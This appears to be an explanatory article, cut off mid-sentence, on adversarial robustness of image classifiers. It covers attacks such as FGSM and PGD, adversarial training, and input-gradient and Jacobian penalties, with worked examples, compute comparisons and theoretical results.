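# Training for robustness indirectly: input-gradient penalties and other regularisers that stand in for the robustness metric

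## What robustness measures, and what it means to optimise it indirectly

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to stay correct when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, and they usually score it by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Nobody can train a model on that score directly, and the closest approximations take a lot of computation. Many methods therefore add an indirect penalty to the training loss. This term targets a related property, most often how steeply the loss rises as the input changes, in the hope of raising robust accuracy.

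A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values), computes one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Extending the same calculation back to the input gives the derivative of the loss with respect to x, called the input gradient. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Both attackers and most of the penalties use this gradient.

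In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify any image they tried by barely changing it. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise that made the images hardly readable still left about half of the predictions correct, while targeted changes about sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They altered a photograph by an amount equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, and the network GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

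### Budgets, norms and two ways of scoring

Whether a change δ counts as small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, each by up to the same amount. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a leaderboard that sets ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on the larger ImageNet. Researchers choose these values so that no allowed change should alter an image's true label.

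With a norm and a budget in hand, the score is

robust accuracy(ε) = share of test pairs (x, y) for which the prediction at x + δ equals y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

At ε = 0 this is clean accuracy, the ordinary score on unaltered inputs.

The other common score asks how far an input has to move before the prediction changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the minimum adversarial distance at x as

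Δ(x) = the smallest ‖r‖₂ for which the prediction at x + r differs from the prediction at x,

and they score a whole classifier by the average of Δ(x)/‖x‖₂ over the data. Both scores describe the same geometry. A correctly classified input counts towards robust accuracy at budget ε when its distance, in the same norm, exceeds ε. The average distance squeezes all of that into one number, and two models with equal averages can differ a good deal in robust accuracy at a given budget.

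For a linear classifier with two classes, where the sign of f(x) = w·x + b decides the label, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is Δ(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Here w is the gradient of the score f(x) with respect to the input, so a smaller gradient means a larger distance, provided that |f(x)| does not shrink along with it. This condition matters for every gradient penalty, because a model can lower its gradients by scaling down all its scores, which doesn't move the boundary.

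For deep networks, neither quantity has a formula. Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, this estimate can only err upwards. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) avoided the problem in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* by using formal verification to construct adversarial examples that were provably the closest to the original inputs. They found that one form of adversarial training raised the necessary distortion by a factor of 4.2. However, such exact methods do not scale to large networks.

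### Attacks and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is a count of right and wrong predictions, and a count moves in steps. If one parameter changes very slightly, almost every prediction stays as it was. The derivative is then zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, write the ideal training problem as a contest between a defender, who picks θ, and an attacker, who picks δ:

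minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{prediction at x + δ ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Besides the steps, there is a worst case inside the average. Evaluating the objective even once means solving a hard search problem for every training image, and the answers go stale as soon as θ moves.

Ordinary training also faces an error count that moves in steps, and it gets round the difficulty by lowering a smooth loss instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, carry this over to the robust problem:

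minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

This is adversarial training. In each round, an attack approximates the inner maximum, and then an update to the parameters lowers the loss on the attacked inputs.

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues. It treats the loss near x as a flat slope, so that a change δ raises it by g·δ, where g is the input gradient. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the best move pushes every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

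δ = ε · sign(g), with an estimated rise in loss of ε · ‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. The rise can be large because the contributions add up. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, its score shifts by ε·m·n, although no single input has moved by more than ε. For logistic regression the FGSM step is exactly the worst case. For deep networks it is an approximation, but a damaging one: with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it gave one such network an error rate of 89.4%.

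Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It moves a short way, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the allowed region:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(gradient of L at x(t)) ],

with α the step size and Π the pull back to the nearest allowed point. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that no attack limited to gradients will do much better. Networks that they trained against PGD kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks in their tests. The conjecture rests on experiments and leaves room for isolated worse points, as they say themselves.

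A network's robustness score depends heavily on the attack used to measure it, as the *DeepFool* measurements show. DeepFool approximates the network by a linear one, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. For GoogLeNet, the average relative distance was 0.0019 when measured with DeepFool and 0.047 with FGSM. Some of that 25-fold gap comes from the set-up, because the FGSM runs used one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the model on 90% of the images, whereas DeepFool fits its perturbation to each image. Still, the FGSM figure alone would have made the network seem far more robust than it was. For such reasons, the field has largely settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks with no settings to tune, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free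 attacks* (2020).

### The chain of substitutions

Adversarial training already replaces the quantity people care about with one that gradient descent can lower. Gradient penalties use a substitute even further removed from that quantity. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) set out the steps from the error count to the gradient in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The last row of the table comes from a proposal by Szegedy and colleagues.

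| Quantity | What it measures | Methods that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error (1 − robust accuracy) | Share of inputs with a wrong prediction somewhere within budget | None directly |
| Worst-case loss | Average of the highest loss within budget | Adversarial training with PGD |
| First-order estimate | Average of L + ε × gradient norm | Adversarial training with FGSM, for small ε |
| Average gradient norm at the training points | Steepness of the loss where the data lie | Gradient penalties with a freely chosen weight |
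| Bounds on each layer | The most that any layer can stretch a change | Penalties on layer weights |

A low enough worst-case loss rules out robust error, but a high one need not mean an error. If the cross-entropy stays below about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for every allowed change, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability and no attack can succeed. Robey and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, shown here with ten classes. One perturbation leaves the correct class at a probability of 0.11, one rival at 0.09 and the others at 0.10 each. The prediction is still right, but the loss is 2.21. Another perturbation puts the correct class at 0.49 and a rival at 0.51, which is an error with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation, which is harmless. Robey and colleagues conclude that standard adversarial training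 does not guarantee better robustness, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the conclusion.

In practice this first gap seems small. Robey and colleagues had the attacker maximise the margin of the highest-scoring wrong class over the right one, which does track errors exactly, and the trained models were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. Their advantage was that they avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data falls late in training.

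The next step replaces the search for the worst δ with the linear estimate behind FGSM. Under this estimate, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state for any norm, an ℓp attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε·‖g‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm on the gradient is the dual of the attack norm, so it is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks. The estimate becomes exact as ε shrinks to zero. At realistic attack sizes it can fail because it ignores curvature, the rate at which the gradient may change between x and x + δ.

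The same work shows how thin the line between direct and indirect methods is. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM inputs. Put the first-order estimate into that objective and it becomes

½·L + ½·(L + ε·‖g‖₁) = L + (ε/2)·‖g‖₁,

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the input gradient. For small enough ε, then, a method that everybody files under adversarial training and a method that everybody files under regularisation are the same. "Indirect" is a matter of degree, and what separates PGD training from a gradient penalty is how much of the region around each input the method examines.

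A typical penalty also differs from the estimate that justifies it. The penalty strength λ is tuned and no longer tied to ε. The norm may not match the attack. For example, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalises the squared ℓ2 norm, then tests against FGSM, an ℓ∞ attack. The penalty also applies only at the training points. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a striking discrepancy between gradient norms on training and test data, so a network can have small gradients at the training points but large ones at the test points used to measure robust accuracy.

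Penalties on layer weights are an even less direct substitute for the robustness metric. Szegedy and colleagues proposed bounding how much each layer can amplify a change in its input; the product of these bounds then limits how much the whole network can amplify it. A small enough product rules out adversarial examples, which is a stronger guarantee than any gradient penalty can give. In practice, the bounds are loose. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the eight bounds range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to roughly 790,000, which is too large to rule out adversarial examples, though they note that large bounds do not show that such examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues ran into a similar problem with an ℓ1 penalty on first-layer weights. Adversarial training on MNIST worked well at ε = 0.25, but a weight penalty with a coefficient of 0.0025 was already too strong and left the network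 stuck at over 5% training error, while smaller coefficients brought no benefit. They argue that the effect of an attack on the adversarial loss fades once the model classifies an input with a good margin, whereas a weight penalty continues to apply.

The direction of the gradient is about as remote from the robustness metric. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) checks how closely the gradient lines up with the shortest path to the decision boundary, as found by DeepFool. The paper uses this as a diagnostic, not a penalty. A penalty on direction alone would not account for distance, because a gradient can point straight at a boundary whether it is near or far.

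### Where gradient penalties came from

Input-gradient penalties are much older than the problem of adversarial robustness. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a term to the training loss that depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its inputs. They called the method double backpropagation and published a further paper on it in 1992. They wanted better accuracy on new characters, and reasoned that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output. Some years later LeCun wrote on his web page that the method made the learned functions smoother and therefore more robust to small distortions of the input. He wrote this before 2005, when the distortions in question came from handwriting and scanning rather than from an attacker.

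Ross and Doshi-Velez adopted double backpropagation as a defence in 2017. They admitted that they had no strong theoretical argument for how large input gradients should be, only the intuition that gradients which vary less and do not vanish should accompany resistance to small perturbations. They chose the λ that gave the best accuracy on adversarial examples made to fool other models, as long as the model kept at least 97% of its accuracy on normal inputs.

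## The penalty terms and how they are computed

Ross and Doshi-Velez, following Drucker and Le Cun, minimise the average over the training data of

L + λ·‖g‖₂²,

where g is the input gradient at a training point and ‖g‖₂² is the sum of its squared entries. Later penalties change the norm, replace the loss with the model's class scores, or look at single layers. These choices affect what a network can do to lower the penalty, which is not always the same as becoming less sensitive, and they affect how much computation each training batch needs.

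### Penalties on the slope of the loss

For ℓ∞ attacks the matching penalty uses the dual norm, ‖g‖₁. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, train ImageNet classifiers on

0.8·L + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖g‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The preprocessing divides pixel values by σ = 0.225, so ε/σ is the attack budget in the units that the network receives. Divide the whole expression by 0.8 and it becomes the first-order estimate behind FGSM with the gradient term weighted one and a half times as heavily. The gradient norm changes drastically early in training, and performance crashed unless they used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a small learning rate at the start. They also raise the weight of the penalty gradually over the first five epochs.

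Whether to square the norm depends on how one models the attacker. In *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) replace the hard limit ε with a term that grows with the square of the perturbation's size and is subtracted from the attacker's gain. Under the linear estimate, the net gain from a perturbation of size r is then r·‖g‖ − r²/(2c), for some constant c. This is largest at r = c·‖g‖, where it equals (c/2)·‖g‖². With a hard limit, the gain is ε·‖g‖. In training, the squared penalty acts mostly on images with the largest gradients and has little effect on those whose gradients are already small, while the plain norm continues to act on both.

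Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried penalising the gradient of the cross-entropy computed against a uniform distribution over all classes instead of the true label. This variant did slightly worse against FGSM and sometimes destabilised training.

### Penalties on the slope of the outputs

A network can lower every penalty on the loss gradient without becoming less sensitive. Let z be the vector of K class scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities (these raw scores are called logits), and let J be their Jacobian, with one row per class. For cross-entropy, the chain rule gives

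g = Jᵀ(p − y),

where p holds the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Once the model gives the correct class nearly all the probability, p − y is close to zero and so is g, however large J may be. A penalty on J itself closes this route. It leaves open the opposite one, shrinking all the scores together, which only the ordinary loss term resists.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the Frobenius norm of J, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries:

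‖J‖F² = the sum over classes k of ‖∇z_k‖₂²,

where ∇z_k, the gradient of class k's score with respect to the input, is row k of J. They add the penalty only in a second phase, after ordinary training has finished, so it can also go on top of an existing network. They work with logits and not with probabilities, because a confident softmax is flat and would hide a steep J again. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* supports that choice a little: in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), a small MNIST comparison came out somewhat better for logits, though the measure there was ordinary accuracy.

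The exact Frobenius norm is expensive. Backpropagation gives the gradient of one number at a time, so J needs one backward pass per class. Jakubovitz and Giryes describe their overhead as a single additional backpropagation step, but that step has to contain K gradients, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate the norm instead:

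1. Draw a random vector v with K entries and length 1.
2. Multiply it into the scores to get a single number, v·z.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to x, which takes one backward pass and yields vᵀJ.
4. Square the length of the result and multiply by K.

Averaged over v, this gives exactly ‖J‖F². The squared entries of v average 1/K, so each row of J contributes 1/K of its squared length, and the cross terms vanish because products of different entries average to zero. A single draw is noisy, but the errors partly cancel across a batch. Hoffman and colleagues expect the error to shrink inversely with the square root of the number of draws times the batch size, so it should be on the order of a tenth for one draw and 100 images. On MNIST, networks trained with one draw were nearly indistinguishable from networks trained with the exact norm. Training took about 1.3 times as long as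 without the penalty, and about twice as long in the slowest case, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

For a linear model, J is the weight matrix, so the penalty is ordinary weight decay, which penalises squared weights. For a deep network, the penalty differs from weight decay because J also depends on which units are active at x.

The Frobenius norm counts some slope that cannot change a prediction. If a change to the input raises every class score by the same amount, their ranking stays as it was. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore work with differences between class gradients. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty is, up to a constant,

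the sum over pairs of classes j < k of ‖∇z_j − ∇z_k‖₂².

The name comes from the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest rate at which it changes anywhere. Jakubovitz and Giryes object that this takes K(K − 1)/2 differences, or 4,950 for 100 classes, where their own penalty needs 100 gradients. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the sum over pairs equals

K·‖J‖F² − ‖the sum over k of ∇z_k‖₂².

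Computing the cross-Lipschitz penalty takes only the same K gradients. It is the Frobenius penalty minus a term that removes the harmless slope that all the classes share.

### Average slope and maximum slope

All of these penalties average over the training points. An attacker looks for the steepest places, so one might prefer to penalise the maximum. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, write down an objective with both:

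average loss + a·(average gradient norm) + b·(Lipschitz constant of the model).

In a training step, the average gradient norm is computed as the mean over the batch, and the Lipschitz constant as the largest gradient norm in the batch. The maximum is used for a proof about generalisation, and only the average is kept for defence against attacks.

The batch maximum is a poor substitute for the Lipschitz constant, which is a maximum over the whole input space. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient on the training data can grossly underestimate the constant. The batch maximum also depends on a single image, so the other images in the batch do not affect that part of the update.

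Penalising the true global maximum might not be desirable either. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between classes, so its global Lipschitz constant mainly reflects those changes. Their guarantee instead uses the largest gradient difference within a ball around each input, and in their experiments these local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. Their penalty is cruder than the guarantee because it uses the gradient differences only at the training points, not the largest ones in the surrounding balls.

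### DREG: a penalty on each layer

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalises each layer separately. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and passes every resulting value z_i through an activation function φ. For a network with M layers the penalty is

(1/M) · the sum over layers and units i of φ′(z_i)²·‖W_i‖₂²,

where W_i holds the weights going into unit i, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The product φ′(z_i)·W_i is the gradient of the unit's output with respect to the layer's input, so for each layer the inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's own Jacobian. A forward pass already produces every z_i, and the penalty needs no backward pass to the input.

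Martnishn argues that individual layers can amplify and distort their inputs even when the input gradient looks well behaved, and that a layer-wise penalty detects this. Such distortion may matter for ordinary accuracy. But an attack depends only on the change that reaches the output, and one layer can stretch its input in directions that do not affect the next layer's output. As a layer-wise penalty, DREG is closer to the layer bounds of Szegedy and colleagues than to the input gradient.

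The experiments cannot settle the matter because they include no adversarial attacks. Martnishn ran 960 trainings, crossing four activation functions, six regularisers, eight datasets and five random seeds, on plain networks with two or three hidden layers. The corruption was wrong labels on 40% of MNIST training images and heavy random noise on heart recordings. Average test accuracy was 76.70% with DREG and 76.27% with no regulariser. DREG significantly outperformed an input-gradient penalty (76.36%). It had no significant lead over dropout, which randomly switches off units in training, or spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. All the DREG runs used the same λ, about 0.003. Martnishn says the findings should not be generalised to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

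*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) uses the name DREG for a different formula: the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from the network's input to each layer, summed over the layers. This is much closer to a penalty on the input-output slope. The paper propagates the Jacobian during the forward pass and says this takes as much computation as a standard forward pass. That is right for one input direction, but a full Jacobian has a column for every input, and an image has thousands of inputs.

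### One update by double backpropagation

An ordinary update runs the network forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get its derivative with respect to the parameters. With the penalty L + λ·‖g‖₂², an update by double backpropagation goes as follows:

1. Run the forward pass and compute L.
2. Run a backward pass to the input, which gives g. The software records this calculation too, so that g remains a function of the parameters θ.
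3. Compute L + λ·‖g‖₂².
4. Run a second backward pass through everything recorded so far, including the backward pass of step 2, to get the derivative with respect to θ.
5. Change θ by a small step against that derivative.

Step 4 takes the most computation because it involves second derivatives, which are the rates at which the input gradient changes as the parameters change. Ross and Doshi-Velez note that this makes the recorded calculation larger and that some software does not support second derivatives for every operation.

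A model with two inputs is small enough to do by hand. Let the score be s = w·x, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) be the probability of the correct class. Take w = (3, 4), x = (0.2, 0.125), λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The forward pass gives s = 1.1, p = 0.750 and L = −ln p = 0.287. The backward pass to the input gives

g = −(1 − p)·w = (−0.749, −0.999), so ‖g‖₂² = 1.559.

The derivative of the loss with respect to w is −(1 − p)·x = (−0.050, −0.031). The penalty equals (1 − p)²·‖w‖₂², where w appears both directly and through p, so its derivative is

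2(1 − p)²·w − 2p(1 − p)²·‖w‖₂²·x = (0.374, 0.499) − (0.468, 0.292) = (−0.094, 0.206).

The term in w shrinks the weights. The term in x raises the score, because a more confident prediction has a smaller loss gradient. The term in x has the stronger effect on the first weight, so the penalty increases it. A step against the sum of the two derivatives gives w = (3.014, 3.982). The squared gradient norm falls from 1.559 to 1.554, and the distance from x to the decision boundary, s/‖w‖₂, grows from 0.2200 to 0.2204. A step on the loss alone would have left both almost unchanged.

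A penalty on the output slope behaves differently on the same model. The gradient of the score is w, so the penalty is ‖w‖₂² = 25. Its derivative with respect to w is (6, 8), so minimising the penalty pushes both weights down, and greater confidence does not lower it.

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so its slope is either 0 or 1, and the slope's derivative with respect to the parameters is zero almost everywhere. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that, as a result, a penalty on the slope of a ReLU network's score gives no gradient to the biases (the constants added before each activation), even though they help decide which units are on. A penalty on the loss gradient still gives the biases some gradient, through p.

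### The same update by finite differences

Finlay and Oberman avoid step 4. They measure the slope by taking a short step and seeing how much the loss rises. With d = g/‖g‖₂, the direction of the input gradient scaled to length 1, and a step size h, they use

‖g‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + h·d) − L(x))/h)².

Each update runs the network forwards and backwards at x to get g, then computes d and detaches it, so the software treats d as a constant afterwards. It then runs the network forwards again at x + h·d, computes the squared difference, and runs an ordinary backward pass to the parameters.

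Holding d constant costs nothing in accuracy as h shrinks. The quantity of interest is g·d, and d already points in the direction that makes it largest, so turning d slightly does not change it to first order. With d constant, the derivative of the penalty is

2 · (L(x + h·d) − L(x))/h · (∇θL(x + h·d) − ∇θL(x))/h,

where ∇θ is the ordinary derivative with respect to the parameters. It appears at two nearby inputs, and the difference between the two values, divided by h, approximates the second derivative that double backpropagation computes exactly.

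In the two-input model, d = (−0.6, −0.8). With h = 0.01, the value that Finlay and Oberman use, the second input is (0.194, 0.117). The score there is 1.05, and the loss is 0.3001, up from 0.2873.

| Quantity | Double backpropagation | Finite difference |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, ‖g‖₂ or its estimate | 1.249 | 1.272 |
| Penalty | 1.559 | 1.619 |
| Derivative of the penalty | (−0.094, 0.206) | (−0.087, 0.226) |
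| Updated weights | (3.014, 3.982) | (3.014, 3.981) |

The gap between 1.249 and 1.272 is almost entirely curvature. Over a short step,

(L(x + h·d) − L(x))/h ≈ ‖g‖₂ + (h/2)·c,

with c the curvature of the loss along d. The penalty therefore falls if the slope falls, and also if the loss bends upwards less sharply. Finlay and Oberman regard this error as useful, because it gives them an indirect hold on how far the linear estimate can go wrong, which an exact gradient norm would not. The hold is limited. It covers one direction per image, and a loss that bends downwards along d lowers the penalty too. The step is also only a fiftieth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Methods that penalise curvature outright look further out.

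For ℓ∞ attacks they set d = sign(g)/√N instead, where N is the number of inputs. The slope along this direction is ‖g‖₁/√N, so the penalty is ‖g‖₁²/N. Constant factors like 1/N make published values of λ hard to compare. Even their own paper multiplies the penalty by λ/2 in the objective but by λ in the algorithm.

### Counting passes

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted the passes through the network that each method needs per batch, and timed each method on the same eight GPUs with a Swin Transformer, an image classifier.

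| Method | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 0.75 |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty, by double backpropagation | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training with three PGD steps | 8 | 2.94 |

Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass, and each PGD step adds another of each. This count treats all passes as equal, but a backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, a ratio that *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) uses in its compute estimates. The timings here still follow the count closely. Training with the penalty took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, and adversarial training took 3.9 times as long.

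Counted the same way, the finite-difference version also needs five passes: a forward and a backward pass at x to find d, a forward pass at x + h·d, and a backward pass to the parameters from each of the two inputs. Its advantage is that all five are ordinary passes. Finlay and Oberman found it about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Full training on CIFAR-10 took about 5.2 hours with the penalty, 2.1 hours without it, and 11 to 12 hours with seven-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, the penalty raised training time from 20.3 hours to between 32.6 and 33.9, somewhat more than the 50% increase they claim.

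Differentiating through the input gradient can be faster than using finite differences. *A Unified Heat-Ball Framework for Fokker–Planck Equations* (2026), a paper on numerical methods for diffusion, reports that it was about 1.5 times faster and used less memory for small, single-output networks on a CPU. Forward-mode differentiation, another option, carries the slope along a chosen direction through the network together with the values. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* uses it to get an exact directional slope in one forward pass, without a second backward pass. A penalty on the loss gradient would still need g first to choose the direction.

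How much computation a gradient penalty saves depends on the attack it replaces. Adversarial training with k steps takes 2(k + 1) passes, so seven steps take 16, compared with five for the penalty. Training on one-step FGSM examples takes only four. FGSM training can still be slower than the penalty if the attacked images are added to the clean ones instead of replacing them. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained on both kinds of image, and FGSM training took nearly three times as long per batch as ordinary training, while their gradient penalty took slightly more than twice as long.

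## Mathematical results: what a small input gradient does and does not guarantee

A gradient penalty uses the slope of the loss at a training point as a guide to the loss everywhere within the perturbation budget. Most of the theory of these penalties concerns how reliable that guide is. Some results show that a small gradient rules out adversarial examples when extra conditions hold, and simple counterexamples show that these conditions are needed.

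### Agreement with adversarial training to first order

Take a network with fixed parameters and an input x with input gradient g. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ + a remainder that shrinks faster than ‖δ‖.

An attacker who ignores the remainder maximises g·δ over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The dual norm ‖g‖* is the largest value of g·δ over perturbations of size 1, so the largest rise in the linear estimate of the loss is ε·‖g‖*. For ℓ∞ attacks, this is the FGSM estimate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, in any norm, training on an equal mix of clean and one-step adversarial inputs adds a penalty of (ε/2)·‖g‖* to the ordinary loss, up to terms that shrink faster than ε.

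The agreement applies to a fixed network, but training can move the parameters to values where the remainder is large. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* quotes an earlier proposal that one-step adversarial training has a degenerate minimum, where a linear function no longer approximates the loss reliably. A network at that minimum resists the one-step attack but can still be highly vulnerable to other attacks. A gradient penalty can fail in the same way because it also ignores the remainder.

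Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the two methods produced nearly the same gradient norms and the same vulnerability at matching ε. But their attacks changed pixels by 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and the remainder has little effect at that size.

They were surprised that penalising the ℓ1 norm gave almost the same results as penalising the ℓ2 norm. Their explanation is that if the entries of g behave like uncorrelated random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, the two norms are proportional, so lowering one lowers the other. Measurements on the trained networks closely matched this. The mismatch between Ross and Doshi-Velez's ℓ2 penalty and their ℓ∞ attack may therefore have mattered less than the theory of dual norms suggests.

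These results concern the loss, which is two steps away from robust accuracy. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2023) derive a first-order estimate of adversarial accuracy itself. Their attacker can perturb some inputs more than others instead of having the same limit for each, and their attacks include FGSM and PGD as special cases.

### Why vulnerability grows with image size

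How large is the gradient before anyone trains the network? Consider a single unit connected directly to d pixels. Standard initialisation draws its weights with variance 1/d, which keeps the output at about the same scale whatever d is, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack pushes every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, and the contributions add up to about

ε · d · (1/√d) = ε·√d.

Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d, because they held the average weight size fixed.

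Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the argument to deep ReLU networks. The derivative of a class score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on, and zero otherwise. With one hidden layer of n units, there are n paths. The usual initialisation gives the weights a variance of 2/d in the first layer and 2/n in the second, and each layer adds a factor of ½ because a ReLU is off about half the time. The square of one path's contribution therefore averages 1/(d·n). Products of different paths' contributions average to zero, so the square of the whole derivative averages 1/d, which doesn't depend on n. The same cancellation works for any number of layers and for convolutions, so a typical gradient entry has size 1/√d and the ℓ1 norm grows as √d. For ℓ2 attacks, the gradient norm stays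 constant, but a budget that allows the same typical change per pixel grows as √d, so the result is the same.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so at initialisation, an attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount changes the loss seven times as much. Starting with smaller weights would not solve this, because in a deep network the signal would vanish before it reached the output.

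The proof assumes that weights are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a unit, and that ReLUs switch off regardless of the weights. Training breaks these assumptions, and networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, do not meet them even before training. The support for trained networks is only experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, and trained a network at each size with PGD attacks of varying strength. The gradient norms still grew with √d, but the growth slowed and eventually disappeared as adversarial training became stronger. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size. The theory also implies that average-pooling layers, which replace a patch of values by its mean, should shrink the gradients a lot. Networks with these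 layers were more robust after training, but less so than predicted, and their gradients had grown to about ten times their initial size.

A steep loss does not yet mean a changed label. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that the label changes too, for random convolutional networks with two classes. With probability at least 0.95, one gradient step flips the prediction, and for an input x whose entries are mostly not close to zero the step has an ℓ2 length of order ‖x‖₂/√d. This is essentially the shortest distance possible, since even a random linear classifier requires a change of that order. Their proof sketch uses three facts:

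1. The score at x is at most some constant A in absolute value.
2. The gradient of the score at x has length at least B.
3. Anywhere within distance 2A/B of x, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most B/3.

The score therefore changes at a rate of at least 2B/3 throughout a distance of 2A/B along the gradient. The total change is at least 4A/3, which is enough to flip the sign. The proof requires a constant number of layers, widths that do not grow too much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

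### Three conditions that rule out an attack

The same three ingredients, turned round, give a guarantee of safety. Finlay and Oberman use a loss that tracks errors:

ℓ(x) = (highest score among the wrong classes) − (score of the right class).

It is negative when the prediction is right, so the threshold for an error is ℓ₀ = 0, and the loss gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) is the lead of the right class. They define the first-order error as

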